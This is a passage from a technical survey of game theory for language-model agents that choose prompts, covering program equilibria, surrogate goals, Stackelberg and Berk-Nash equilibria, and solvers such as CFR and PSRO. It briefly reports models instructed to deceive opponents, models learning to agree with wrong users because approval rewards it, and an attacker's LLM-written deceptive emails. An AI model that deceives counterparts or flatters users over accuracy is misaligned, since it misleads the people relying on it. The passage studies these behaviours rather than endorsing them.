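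Kolumbus and Nisan studied auctions in which agents bid on behalf of users. They found that when the winner pays the second-highest bid, users gain by misreporting to their own agents how much they value the item, although honest bidding is normally best in such auctions. When winners pay their own bids, users prefer to report truthfully.

These theorems depend on the algorithms' average play settling at an equilibrium of the game the users reported. A language-model agent that reads the record of earlier rounds could also respond to the effects of an opponent's prompt, but nothing guarantees its regret will be low.

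### Prompts that read each other

Players could also publish their prompts and let each model read both before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this idea in 2004 for computer programs that read each other's code, and called the resulting equilibria "program equilibria". For the single-round prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy and otherwise defects (described in Oesterheld, 2018, *Robust program equilibrium*).

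A prompt version would be "Cooperate if the other player's prompt is identical to this one. Otherwise defect." If both players use it and both models obey, each player earns 3 with the payoffs used earlier. If one player submits any other text, the other player's model defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

When models read both prompts, each model's action distribution depends on the pair of prompts. The formula *P U Q*ᵀ then no longer gives the payoff table, so the players must work out the payoffs for each pair separately. Zhu's Theorem 1 still applies if the prompt sets are finite.

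Matching exact text is fragile. If one player adds a comma or translates the prompt into French, both models defect and each player earns 1, even though both wanted to cooperate. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by cooperating with a program that always defects. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that program equilibria can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself. The players must therefore agree on one of many equilibria as well as on the exact wording of their prompts.

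Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent's program would do against it, regardless of how that program is worded. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally. The others copy that move, so both players cooperate. If the probability is 5%, an opponent that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, well below the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

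Another program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of it cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this with a computer proof checker. They also analysed a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. When it plays the first program, it cooperates and the first defects, so it earns 0 and the first earns 5.

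Both solutions suit computer code better than prompts. Simulating a language model takes many runs, and it is usually impossible to prove what the model will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* instead proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. A model could recognise a conditional offer to cooperate even if the wording is unfamiliar. But it could also misread the offer, or mistake a prompt that only looks cooperative for a genuine offer, so this approach lacks the guarantee that exact copies provided.

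### Tests with language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and still 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

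The open model Kimi-K2 then wrote programs for both players. The programs played ten rounds and could read each other's code. Each agent saw the opponent's code and the results before writing its next program, and this cycle ran ten times in each of ten separate runs. Each agent had one of three instructions: maximise payoff, maximise payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helps.

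Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which instructions with above-average payoffs become more common, to see which instructions would last. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction could take over and persist. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins and lose 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour. There, the plain instruction to maximise payoff always took over.

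A player can therefore do well with an instruction that forbids exploitation, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. But the ability to read the opponent's code may not be the reason. Over ten rounds, strategies such as tit for tat can reward cooperation without looking at the opponent's program. The agents increasingly wrote programs of that kind, and after the first cycle their programs used the opponent's code much less.

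That explanation doesn't apply when the game is played only once. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model saw a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the two players were, rather than the opponent's prompt. The researchers took ten samples at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores.

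The models' written reasoning was based mostly on their own payoffs rather than the other player's welfare. Many treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues build a similar idea into a new definition of equilibrium, in which a player who changes strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability *b*. With the payoffs used here, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects 1 × *b* + 5 × (1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if *b* is above one half.

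The cooperation barely depended on how the researchers measured similarity, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models responded even to random scores. A player could exploit this by telling its agent to defect while leaving the score unchanged, which would earn it a payoff of 5 against an opponent that trusts the score. A similarity score can sustain cooperation between players who choose prompts only if it falls when one of them switches to a prompt that makes its agent defect.

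### False goals that help both sides

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for instructions that leave every player at least as well off, however the agents would otherwise have played. In their example, two countries claim the same desert and each delegates the decision to a representative. Each representative can send an army to demand the desert, or use the army only for defence and give the desert up:

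| | Demand | Give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Give up | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also leave their armies at home, but an unarmed country would be defenseless against an armed one. If neither is armed and both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. The countries therefore tell their representatives to consider only the unarmed options, and to treat two competing demands as worth −3 to each country. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and the other outcomes are unchanged. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could gain by arming.

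The countries only need their representatives to play two games with the same structure in the same way. They do not need to agree on who should get the desert or predict what the representatives will do. It is doubtful that language models would play this consistently, because their choices can change with the order of the options. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found that safe Pareto improvements are much more common in randomly generated games when players can promise payments to each other.

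A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless the company leaves a market. If the company's agent cares just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. The threat is as likely to work as before, but the company suffers no harm if the rival carries it out. This works only if the rival believes that the agent has this goal.

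Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus a surrogate goal and tested them on 101 threats. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked much less well than further training or a procedure with three separate prompts. In that procedure, the model first detects a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds only to the rewritten version.

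The simple prompt also changed the models' behaviour when money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat. The probability of acting to save the money shifted by a little over 5 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they did not. With the three-prompt procedure, the shift was between 1 and 5 points. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better. With the older models, a rival who had read the prompt would still have had to test the agent before relying on it to pursue the goal described in the prompt.

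## What changes when one player moves first or must guess how the other reasons?

A player who moves first can influence the other player's reply. Whether this helps depends on what the other player gets to see. Economists call games with this structure Stackelberg games. The leader moves first, and the follower observes something about the leader's choice and then makes a best response. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives this example, with the leader's payoff first:

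| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader plays top, which earns it 1 point more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is left, and the leader gets 2. If the follower sees the leader's move first, the leader should play bottom, because the follower then plays right and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still if it can commit to playing each move with a announced probability and the follower must respond before learning which move comes up. If the leader plays top slightly less than half the time, the follower still prefers right, and the leader averages almost 3.5. Committing to bottom alone raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, which contradicts Garrido-Merchán's claim that a leader restricted to unmixed strategies captures none of the gain from commitment.

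A leader who commits to a mixed strategy that the follower can see can earn at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This guarantee fails when the follower sees the leader's actual move. In matching pennies, for example, a player who shows its coin first loses every time. The leader in Zhu's game also lacks the guarantee, because the follower sees the message that the leader's model has written.

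### From the leader's prompt to the follower's action

In Zhu's LLM-Stackelberg game, each player has a set of prompts and a language model, as in the simultaneous game. The leader, A, chooses a prompt *x*, and its model writes a message *m* with probability *p*(*m* | *x*). The follower, D, sees the message but not the prompt. D then chooses its own prompt *y*, and its model, given *m* and *y*, takes action *d* with probability *q*(*d* | *m*, *y*). The message and the action determine both payoffs, *u*(*m*, *d*) for A and *w*(*m*, *d*) for D.

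The solution starts with the follower. After receiving message *m*, D chooses the prompt *y* that maximises its own expected payoff:

Σ*d* *q*(*d* | *m*, *y*) *w*(*m*, *d*)

Let *y*\*(*m*) be that prompt. A is assumed to know D's payoffs, prompts and model, so it can work out *y*\*(*m*) for every message. It then chooses the prompt *x* that maximises

Σ*m* *p*(*m* | *x*) Σ*d* *q*(*d* | *m*, *y*\*(*m*)) *u*(*m*, *d*)

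Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is selling an item that costs it nothing and is worth 8 to D. A's model asks for either 9 or 5. It asks for 9 in 80% of cases under the prompt "Be firm" and in 30% of cases under "Be friendly". D's two prompts lead its model to accept with these probabilities:

| D's prompt | A asks for 9 | A asks for 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Haggle" | 10% | 70% |
| "Close the deal" | 70% | 95% |

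At a price of 9, D loses 1 by accepting, so it uses "Haggle", and A averages 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. At a price of 5, D gains 3 by accepting, so it uses "Close the deal", and A averages 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. A therefore does best with "Be friendly", which earns it 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 4.75 = 3.60, compared with 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4.75 = 1.67 for "Be firm".

D's best prompt depends on the message, so D's strategy is a rule that assigns a prompt to each message. Zhu's formal definition lists a single follower prompt, but the later version in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* uses a rule. The rule must be optimal for every message, including those A never sends. Otherwise D could influence A by threatening a reply that D would not want to give.

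If there are finitely many prompts and messages, this game always has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. D picks a best prompt for each message, and A picks a best prompt given D's rule for responding to messages.

### An error in the leader's objective

Zhu's formula for the leader's best expected payoff, given before the formal definition, has the follower choose the prompt that maximises *u*, the leader's payoff, instead of *w*, the follower's. The cybersecurity chapter repeats the formula and describes this step as the follower's own optimisation. The chapter's formal definition has the follower maximise its own payoff, which must be what Zhu intends.

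In the example, the error reverses A's choice. Under the faulty formula, D uses "Close the deal" at a price of 9, so A averages 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 at that price. "Be firm" then appears to earn A 0.8 × 6.3 + 0.2 × 4.75 = 5.99, and "Be friendly" 5.22. A seller who trusted the formula would use "Be firm" and get 1.67 instead of the expected 5.99. The formula never understates the leader's payoff, and it is correct when both players want the same outcome.

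### When the follower is indifferent

Zhu also writes that all of the follower's optimal prompts induce the same behaviour, without giving a proof. They do give the follower the same expected payoff, but they can lead to different actions. Suppose the item is worth 9 to D instead of 8. At a price of 9, D now gets 0 whether it accepts or not, so both of its prompts are optimal. A averages 6.3 from that price if D uses "Close the deal" and 0.9 if D uses "Haggle". A's expected payoffs are:

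| | D settles the tie in A's favour | D settles the tie against A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Be firm" | 5.99 | 1.67 |
| "Be friendly" | 5.22 | 3.60 |

A's best prompt depends on how D settles the tie. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, and A uses "Be firm". In a weak one, the follower settles them against the leader, and A uses "Be friendly". Zhu assumes the worst case for the leader when defining the classical game but gives no rule for the version with prompts. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), the leader sends a signal, and the follower decides how long a prompt to use and how much to spend on tools. The paper deals with ties by assuming either that the follower always gives one definite response or that ties go the leader's way.

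A leader tends to create ties between the follower's options by pursuing its own interest. A seller who can name any price, for example, wants to ask for exactly what the item is worth to the buyer, which leaves the buyer indifferent between buying and not buying. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the leader's best mixture also leaves the follower indifferent. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that when the follower sees the mixture, for almost all leader payoffs, the best commitment either involves no mixing or leaves the follower with another best response that earns the leader less.

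The leader can often avoid the problem by giving up a small amount. If A asks for 8.99, D gains by accepting and uses "Close the deal", so A averages 6.29 at that price. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that leaders can nearly always do this in classical games. But here the leader needs a prompt that makes its model ask for 8.99. If the model only ever asks for 9 or 5, the tie-breaking rule still matters. Bulinski and colleagues mention the same difficulty in security games where practical constraints prevent a defender from making small adjustments.

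### Acting on a simplified model of the follower

In practice, A may not know D's payoffs, prompts or model. Zhu's conjectural reasoning equilibrium therefore gives A a family of simplified models of D, called conjectures. Each conjecture predicts how likely D is to take each action after each message. The equilibrium consists of a prompt and a conjecture that satisfy two conditions:

- the prompt maximises A's expected payoff if the conjecture is right;
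- no other conjecture in the family is closer to D's actual behaviour, averaged over the messages that A's prompt produces.

*Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) had already defined an equilibrium for leaders who act on conjectures, without involving language models.

Zhu measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same actions, it is

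KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ*d* *P*(*d*) ln(*P*(*d*) / *Q*(*d*))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value changes if *P* and *Q* swap places. If *P* gives two actions 50% each and *Q* gives them 90% and 10%, then KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is 0.51 and KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is 0.37. Zhu puts the conjecture first and the actual behaviour second.

### How a wrong conjecture can last

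Suppose another seller can ask for 100 or 8, with one prompt for each price. The buyer always accepts 8 and accepts 100 in 10% of cases, so asking for 100 earns 10 on average. The seller's family contains two conjectures, and both correctly predict that the buyer will accept 8. One predicts that the buyer never accepts 100, and the other predicts that it accepts that price 30% of the time.

A seller who believes that the buyer never accepts 100 will ask for 8, and the buyer will accept, as the conjecture predicts. The divergence is averaged only over the messages the seller sends, so it is zero and no other conjecture fits better. The seller's prompt and conjecture therefore form an equilibrium. The seller keeps earning 8 when it could average 10, because it never asks for 100 and so never learns that the buyer sometimes accepts. Adding the correct conjecture to the family would not help,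 since it would predict the response to a price of 8 no better.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium and the order of the divergence

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) developed a general theory of players whose models of the world may be wrong. Each player has a family of possible models and believes only in those that best fit what actually happens, with fit weighted by how often the player takes each action. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy given these beliefs. If a player's family includes the true model but several models fit equally well, the player may still be wrong about actions it never takes. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, and the seller who never asks for 100 is in one. If every player's family includes the true model and their observations rule out all others, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

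Esponda and Pouzo put the actual distribution first in the divergence because a learner who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule ends up believing only the models with the smallest divergence in this order. After *t* observations, the odds of a worse-fitting model against a better one shrink roughly in proportion to exp(−*t*Δ), where Δ is the difference between their divergences.

The two orders penalise different mistakes. With the actual distribution first, the divergence is infinite if a model rules out something that happens. With the conjecture first, it is infinite if the conjecture predicts something that never happens, but a conjecture can rule out real events at a modest penalty. These are the divergences when the seller asks for 100:

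| Conjecture | Actual distribution first | Conjecture first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer never accepts | Infinite | 0.105 |
| The buyer accepts 30% of the time | 0.116 | 0.154 |

The seller adopts the conjecture with the smallest divergence in each column. Suppose the seller's model follows its prompt only 95% of the time and otherwise asks for the other price. A seller using the prompt for 8 then sometimes asks for 100 by accident, and the buyer sometimes accepts. If the divergence takes the actual distribution first, this rules out the belief that the buyer never accepts 100. The seller adopts the 30% conjecture, switches prompts and averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. With Zhu's order, the seller still believes that the buyer never accepts 100, even though it has seen the buyer do so. It keeps using the prompt for the low price and averages 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.1.

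The order would not matter here if the family included the correct figure of 10%, because both versions would select it. But Zhu introduces conjectures for leaders who lack a correct model, and for those leaders the order can affect the outcome.

Zhu describes the leader as refining its conjecture from recorded responses, which fits Esponda and Pouzo's order better. The leader can directly compare how well different conjectures predict a sample of responses. Zhu's order also requires the actual probability of each response, which the leader would have to estimate separately. In *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026), Zhu and Han put the actual distribution first when they study a single decision-maker with a wrong model. In computer security, *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) uses a variant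 of Berk-Nash equilibrium for an attacker and a defender who may both hold wrong conjectures, and proves that their conjectures converge to the best fits.

### When no conjecture is stable

A conjectural equilibrium in Zhu's sense may not exist, because it requires one fixed prompt and one fixed conjecture. An example from Esponda and Pouzo shows how this can happen. A seller charges either 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller believes that sales follow a straight line, *a* − *b* × price, but considers only values of *a* from 33 to 40 and of *b* from 3 to 3.5. These ranges exclude the correct line, which has *a* = 42 and *b* = 4.

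If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. This line correctly predicts sales of 34 at a price of 2, but wrongly predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller wants to charge 10. If it always charges 10, several lines fit its sales perfectly, but all of them predict revenue of at least 53.6 at a price of 2, so it wants to charge 2. A seller with one prompt for each price therefore has no stable combination of prompt and conjecture. The order of the divergence makes no difference here, because sales vary around the average in the same way at both prices.

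The game has an equilibrium only if the seller mixes, charging 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other. The best-fitting line then predicts the same revenue at both prices, so the seller is willing to mix. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has a Berk-Nash equilibrium if players can mix and their models meet mild conditions.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models that learn from feedback. If a model cannot distinguish a user's approval from accuracy, it may learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. The approval it receives then appears to confirm that agreeing was right. Xu and colleagues find that, depending on the rewards, this behaviour can become permanent or alternate with accurate answers, much as the seller alternates between prices.

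### Learning that stops too early

Even a seller who chooses among many prices or budgets, and gets new evidence with each change of plan, can keep a mistaken belief. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that this evidence usually stops arriving before the seller corrects the mistake. Suppose advertising costs *x*²/2 and brings in average sales of 1 + 2*x*. A seller who believes that sales are 2 + *x* will choose *x* = 1, because a little more advertising would then cost as much as the seller expects it to bring in. The seller expects sales of 3 and gets 3 on average, so it has no reason to doubt its belief. Its average profit is 2.5, but it would be 3 at *x* = 2.

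The seller could discover the mistake by varying its advertising. But as its beliefs settle, so does its budget, and it learns less and less about how advertising affects sales. Kaji and colleagues study learners who start out treating every such straight line as possible and update by Bayes' rule. They assume that the learner's choice changes smoothly with its beliefs, and that it responds to a change in the estimated effect of advertising even when predicted sales at the current budget stay the same. For almost every true line where these conditions hold, the learner never discovers it.

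Their results cover AI agents that repeatedly make the same kind of decision and maximise only the current payoff. A user could counter this by making the agent occasionally try other actions. A language model's randomness might have the same effect, as it did for the seller whose model sometimes output the wrong price.

### The deceptive-email example

Zhu illustrates the conjectural equilibrium with an attacker who uses a language model to write deceptive emails. The attacker is the leader, and the recipient is a follower whose model decides whether to click a link. The attacker gets a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Zhu assumes that the attacker's best prompt produces one particular email with probability 0.94, and that the recipient clicks its link with probability 0.27. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0.94 × 0.27 ≈ 0.254, which Zhu describes as a 25.4% success rate per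 message.

Both probabilities are assumed, so the figure illustrates the formula and is not a measurement of real attacks. The calculation also assumes that the other 6% of emails always fail. If recipients always clicked the links in those emails, the total would be 31.4%. Zhu names several conjectures about the recipient, such as that it is sensitive to deadlines or averse to risk, but does not calculate how well any of them fits. Zhu therefore does not check either condition for a conjectural equilibrium in this example.

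If clicking is worse for the recipient than ignoring the email, the recipient's best prompt is the one that makes a click least likely. The assumed click rate of 27% can therefore be part of an equilibrium only if none of the recipient's other prompts would lower it. Even one effective warning prompt would lower the rate and reduce the attacker's payoff.

A more basic problem is that the recipient's payoff in Zhu's model depends only on the email and the response, whereas a real recipient also cares whether the email is genuine. Suppose a recipient who clicks a link gains 1 if the email is genuine and loses 10 if it is malicious. If attackers send 5 malicious emails for every 100 genuine ones with the same wording, a recipient who clicks gains about 0.48 on average. If they send 20, the recipient loses about 0.83 on average. The recipient's best response therefore depends on how often attackers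 use that wording, and so on the prompts they choose. The model omits this dependence, although the cybersecurity chapter starts from signalling games, in which payoffs can depend on what the sender knows.

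## How can players find an equilibrium over prompts?

The earlier examples simply stated how a model behaves under each prompt. Players who use real models have to find this out by experiment, usually in five steps:

1. choose a few candidate prompts for each player;
2. run the agents against each other many times with every pair of prompts;
3. average the results to get a payoff table;
4. compute an equilibrium of that table;
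5. look for a prompt that earns more against this equilibrium, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The procedure ends when the search in step 5 finds nothing better. To carry it out, a player must be able to run both sides, which requires the opponent's model or a good substitute, and some idea of the opponent's payoffs.

### Estimating the payoff table

Steps 2 to 4 are the core of empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for games that are easier to simulate than to write down. Given a simulator and a list of strategies for each player, the method uses simulations to estimate a payoff table, called an empirical game, and then finds the table's equilibria. A strategy can be more than a single move. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) treats strategies as styles of play that agents follow throughout a longer game, and this description fits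 prompts well.

Each table entry is an average over simulated plays, so the simulation time is proportional to the number of strategy combinations, as *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains. With ten prompts per player, two players have 100 combinations and three players have 1,000.

Each pair of prompts also needs many plays. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of a single play is at most 1, and the standard error of an average over *n* plays is at most 1/√*n*. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 can therefore take 1/0.02² = 2,500 plays per pair, or 250,000 for a ten-by-ten table.

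*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) used 500 simulations per combination, which would be too few for some comparisons between prompts. In the first rock-paper-scissors example, the exploiting prompt earned 0.08 per game against a biased opponent, and the uniform prompt earned 0. The uniform prompt would look better about 6% of the time after 500 plays of each, and about once in 3,000 attempts after 2,500 plays of each.

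Small errors in the table have a limited effect on the equilibrium. A player deciding whether to switch prompts compares two entries, so if every entry is within 0.05 of the truth, the estimated gain from switching is within 0.1 of the true gain. An exact equilibrium of the estimated table is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the real game, in which nobody can gain more than 0.1 by switching. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves guarantees of this kind for finite numbers of simulations. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. For a ten-by-ten zero-sum table, this bound guarantees that all 100 entries are within 0.05 of the truth, with 95% confidence, after about 6,600 plays per pair.

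In a game with a single simultaneous move, neither agent sees the other's move, so a player can estimate each prompt's action distribution separately and calculate the table as *P U Q*ᵀ. With ten prompts on each side, this takes 20 estimates instead of 100. If the model answers in one word and its provider reveals the token probabilities, one run per prompt is enough. This method fails if the agents exchange messages, because each agent's behaviour then depends on what the other writes.

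### Solving games with several messages

A player who can change its instruction during a conversation has very many plans. Suppose it writes two messages, picks one of four tones for each, and sees one of four possible replies in between. It has 4 choices for the first tone and 4⁴ = 256 rules for choosing the second tone based on the reply, which makes 4 × 256 = 1,024 plans.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) avoids listing every strategy. It takes a tree of possible conversations with payoffs at the ends and returns a probability for each instruction at each decision point. The example has only 17 decision points, one for the first message and one for each combination of first tone and reply. At every point, the algorithm calculates how much more the player would have earned with each alternative instruction. It weights this difference, called regret, by the probability that the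 opponent's choices and chance would lead to that point. The algorithm then makes instructions with positive total regret more likely and repeats the calculation. The final result is the average of the strategies over all repetitions.

The matching-pennies table with A80, A30, D70 and D20 shows why the average matters. If the players start with A80 and D70, D's regret for not choosing D20 is 0.6, because D20 would have won 0.36 instead of losing 0.24. D switches, A soon follows, and they repeat the cycle described earlier. But A's share of time on A80 approaches 0.4 and D's share on D70 approaches 0.6, their equilibrium values. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages always approach an equilibrium.

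### Searching for new prompts

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) automate step 5. The algorithm starts with a short list of strategies and computes an equilibrium of their payoff table. It then uses an "oracle", which can be any procedure that searches for new strategies, to look for a best response to that equilibrium. The algorithm adds the result to the list and repeats the process.

Suppose one prompt makes an agent always play rock, another paper and a third scissors, and both players start with only the rock prompt. The best response to rock is paper, so the search adds the paper prompt to the list. In the equilibrium of the game with these two prompts, both players use paper. The best response to that is scissors, so the search adds the scissors prompt too. With all three prompts, the equilibrium is to use each a third of the time. No prompt averages more than 0 against that mix,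 so the search stops. But if the oracle failed to find the scissors prompt, the search would stop with both players using paper, and an opponent with the scissors prompt would win every game.

| Method | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical game-theoretic analysis | A simulator and a list of strategies | An estimated payoff table and its equilibria |
| CFR | A game tree with payoffs | Average probabilities of each option at each decision point |
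| PSRO | A few strategies, a way to estimate payoffs and an oracle | A longer list of strategies and an equilibrium over it |

### Tones and arguments for PaLM 2

Gemp and colleagues applied CFR and PSRO to instructions for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Besides the fruit trading and debates described earlier, their agents scheduled meetings, and the instruction set which day an agent would propose. An unguided agent received the instruction "any", which left the choice to the model.

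They measured the distance from equilibrium by NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. In the matching-pennies table, A80 against D70 has a NashConv of 0.6, because A cannot gain and D can gain 0.6. An exact equilibrium has a NashConv of 0. The second measure was the gain to a player who adopts the solver's instructions while the opponent remains unguided. These are the averages over 200 generated games in each domain:

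| Domain | NashConv when both follow the solver | Gain from adopting the solver's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Fruit trading | 0.009 | 0.038 |

In every domain, the gain from guidance was about four times the remaining NashConv. The solver therefore came fairly close to an equilibrium, but only of the game it was given, in which players chose from a short list of instructions and a language model scored the payoffs.

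Gemp and colleagues tested how accurately the larger PaLM 2 model scored dialogues with known results. Its average error was 7% of the possible range for meetings and 6% for fruit, but 14% for completed fruit trades. In one dialogue where the traders had agreed on nothing, the model wrongly reported a swap of six kiwis for four blueberries, then valued the blueberries using the wrong trader's preferences. If such mistakes favour one tone, running more simulations will not remove the bias.

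The agents did not always follow their instructions either. A classifier that read the larger model's fruit-trading messages recognised the intended tone 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and only 17% of the time when the tone was "submissive". The equilibrium is still valid, because a payoff table records what a prompt leads to, whatever its wording, but it is hard to interpret. "Submissive" was the most likely tone in the first fruit-trading equilibrium, and its success may have had little to do with submissiveness.

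For PSRO, the language model served as the oracle. It proposed several new tones, and Gemp and colleagues tested each against the current equilibrium and added the best one to the list. The fruit-trading run started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", in that order. By the end, "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic" had most of the probability. Gemp and colleagues also describe oracles that show the model the scores of earlier prompts and ask it to improve on them, or that ask for new categories of instruction besides tone.

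The best response found by sampling prompts may not be the best one available. If the model proposes a better prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a search with 100 attempts misses it about 90% of the time. Noise also inflates the winner's score. If a player measures ten equally good prompts with a standard error of 0.1 each, the highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average. Testing the winner again on fresh plays removes this bias, but no amount of testing can rule out a better prompt.

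Solving a new game tree for every negotiation takes a lot of computation, so Gemp and colleagues also trained a small neural network to imitate the solver. They then let players choose between the imitator and the unguided model in games that were not in the network's training data. In the approximate equilibrium, players picked the imitator about 76% of the time for fruit trading and 44% for scheduling meetings.

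### Actions, programs and written policies

In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) used similar loops to choose actions instead of prompts. In one game, Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins. When the researchers asked Llama-2-70B directly for a move, its two most common answers left two battlefields empty, which made winning impossible.

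They compared three ways of improving on this. In the first, the model repeatedly responds to its own previous strategy. The second is based on fictitious play, a classical method in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. The third is a version of PSRO. This table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies, meaning the gain available from a best response to them:

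| Game | Respond to the last strategy | Fictitious play | PSRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordering players in a tennis match | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

Responding only to the last strategy works badly because the strategies cycle. In Colonel Blotto, they repeated every three rounds, each beating the one before it but not necessarily earlier ones. Fictitious play settled after 5 rounds and PSRO after 22. The unaided model also had fairly low exploitability because it spread its choices almost evenly over all 45 ways of dividing the troops, so low exploitability is not always a sign of good reasoning.

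Kempinski and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their PSRO algorithm reaches a Nash equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every possible strategy. The proof relies on the algorithm's list of strategies eventually containing every strategy in the game. That is feasible for 45 troop allocations, but not for the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write strategies as programs. In each of 20 iterations, the model received the rules and either the programs in the current equilibrium or a summary of them, and wrote a program to beat them. One version let the model revise a losing program up to ten times. Another used AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many variants of a program and keeps developing the best ones.

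They tested the results in matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots, most of them from programming competitions. The figures are wins minus losses per match:

| Strategy | Average over all bots | Result against the most damaging bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs with revision | 160 | −38 |
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 51 | −25 |
| Programs written without information about opponents | 135 | −614 |
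| Neural networks trained with standard PSRO | −109 | −423 |
| A 27-billion-parameter language model choosing every move | 193 | −67 |

The model needed information about what it was responding to. Without it, its programs still beat most bots but lost very badly to one. Of the model-written programs, AlphaEvolve's were the hardest to exploit but won less from weak bots, as expected from a search for equilibrium. The worst case was measured against only these 43 bots, so an opponent designed to beat the programs could do more damage.

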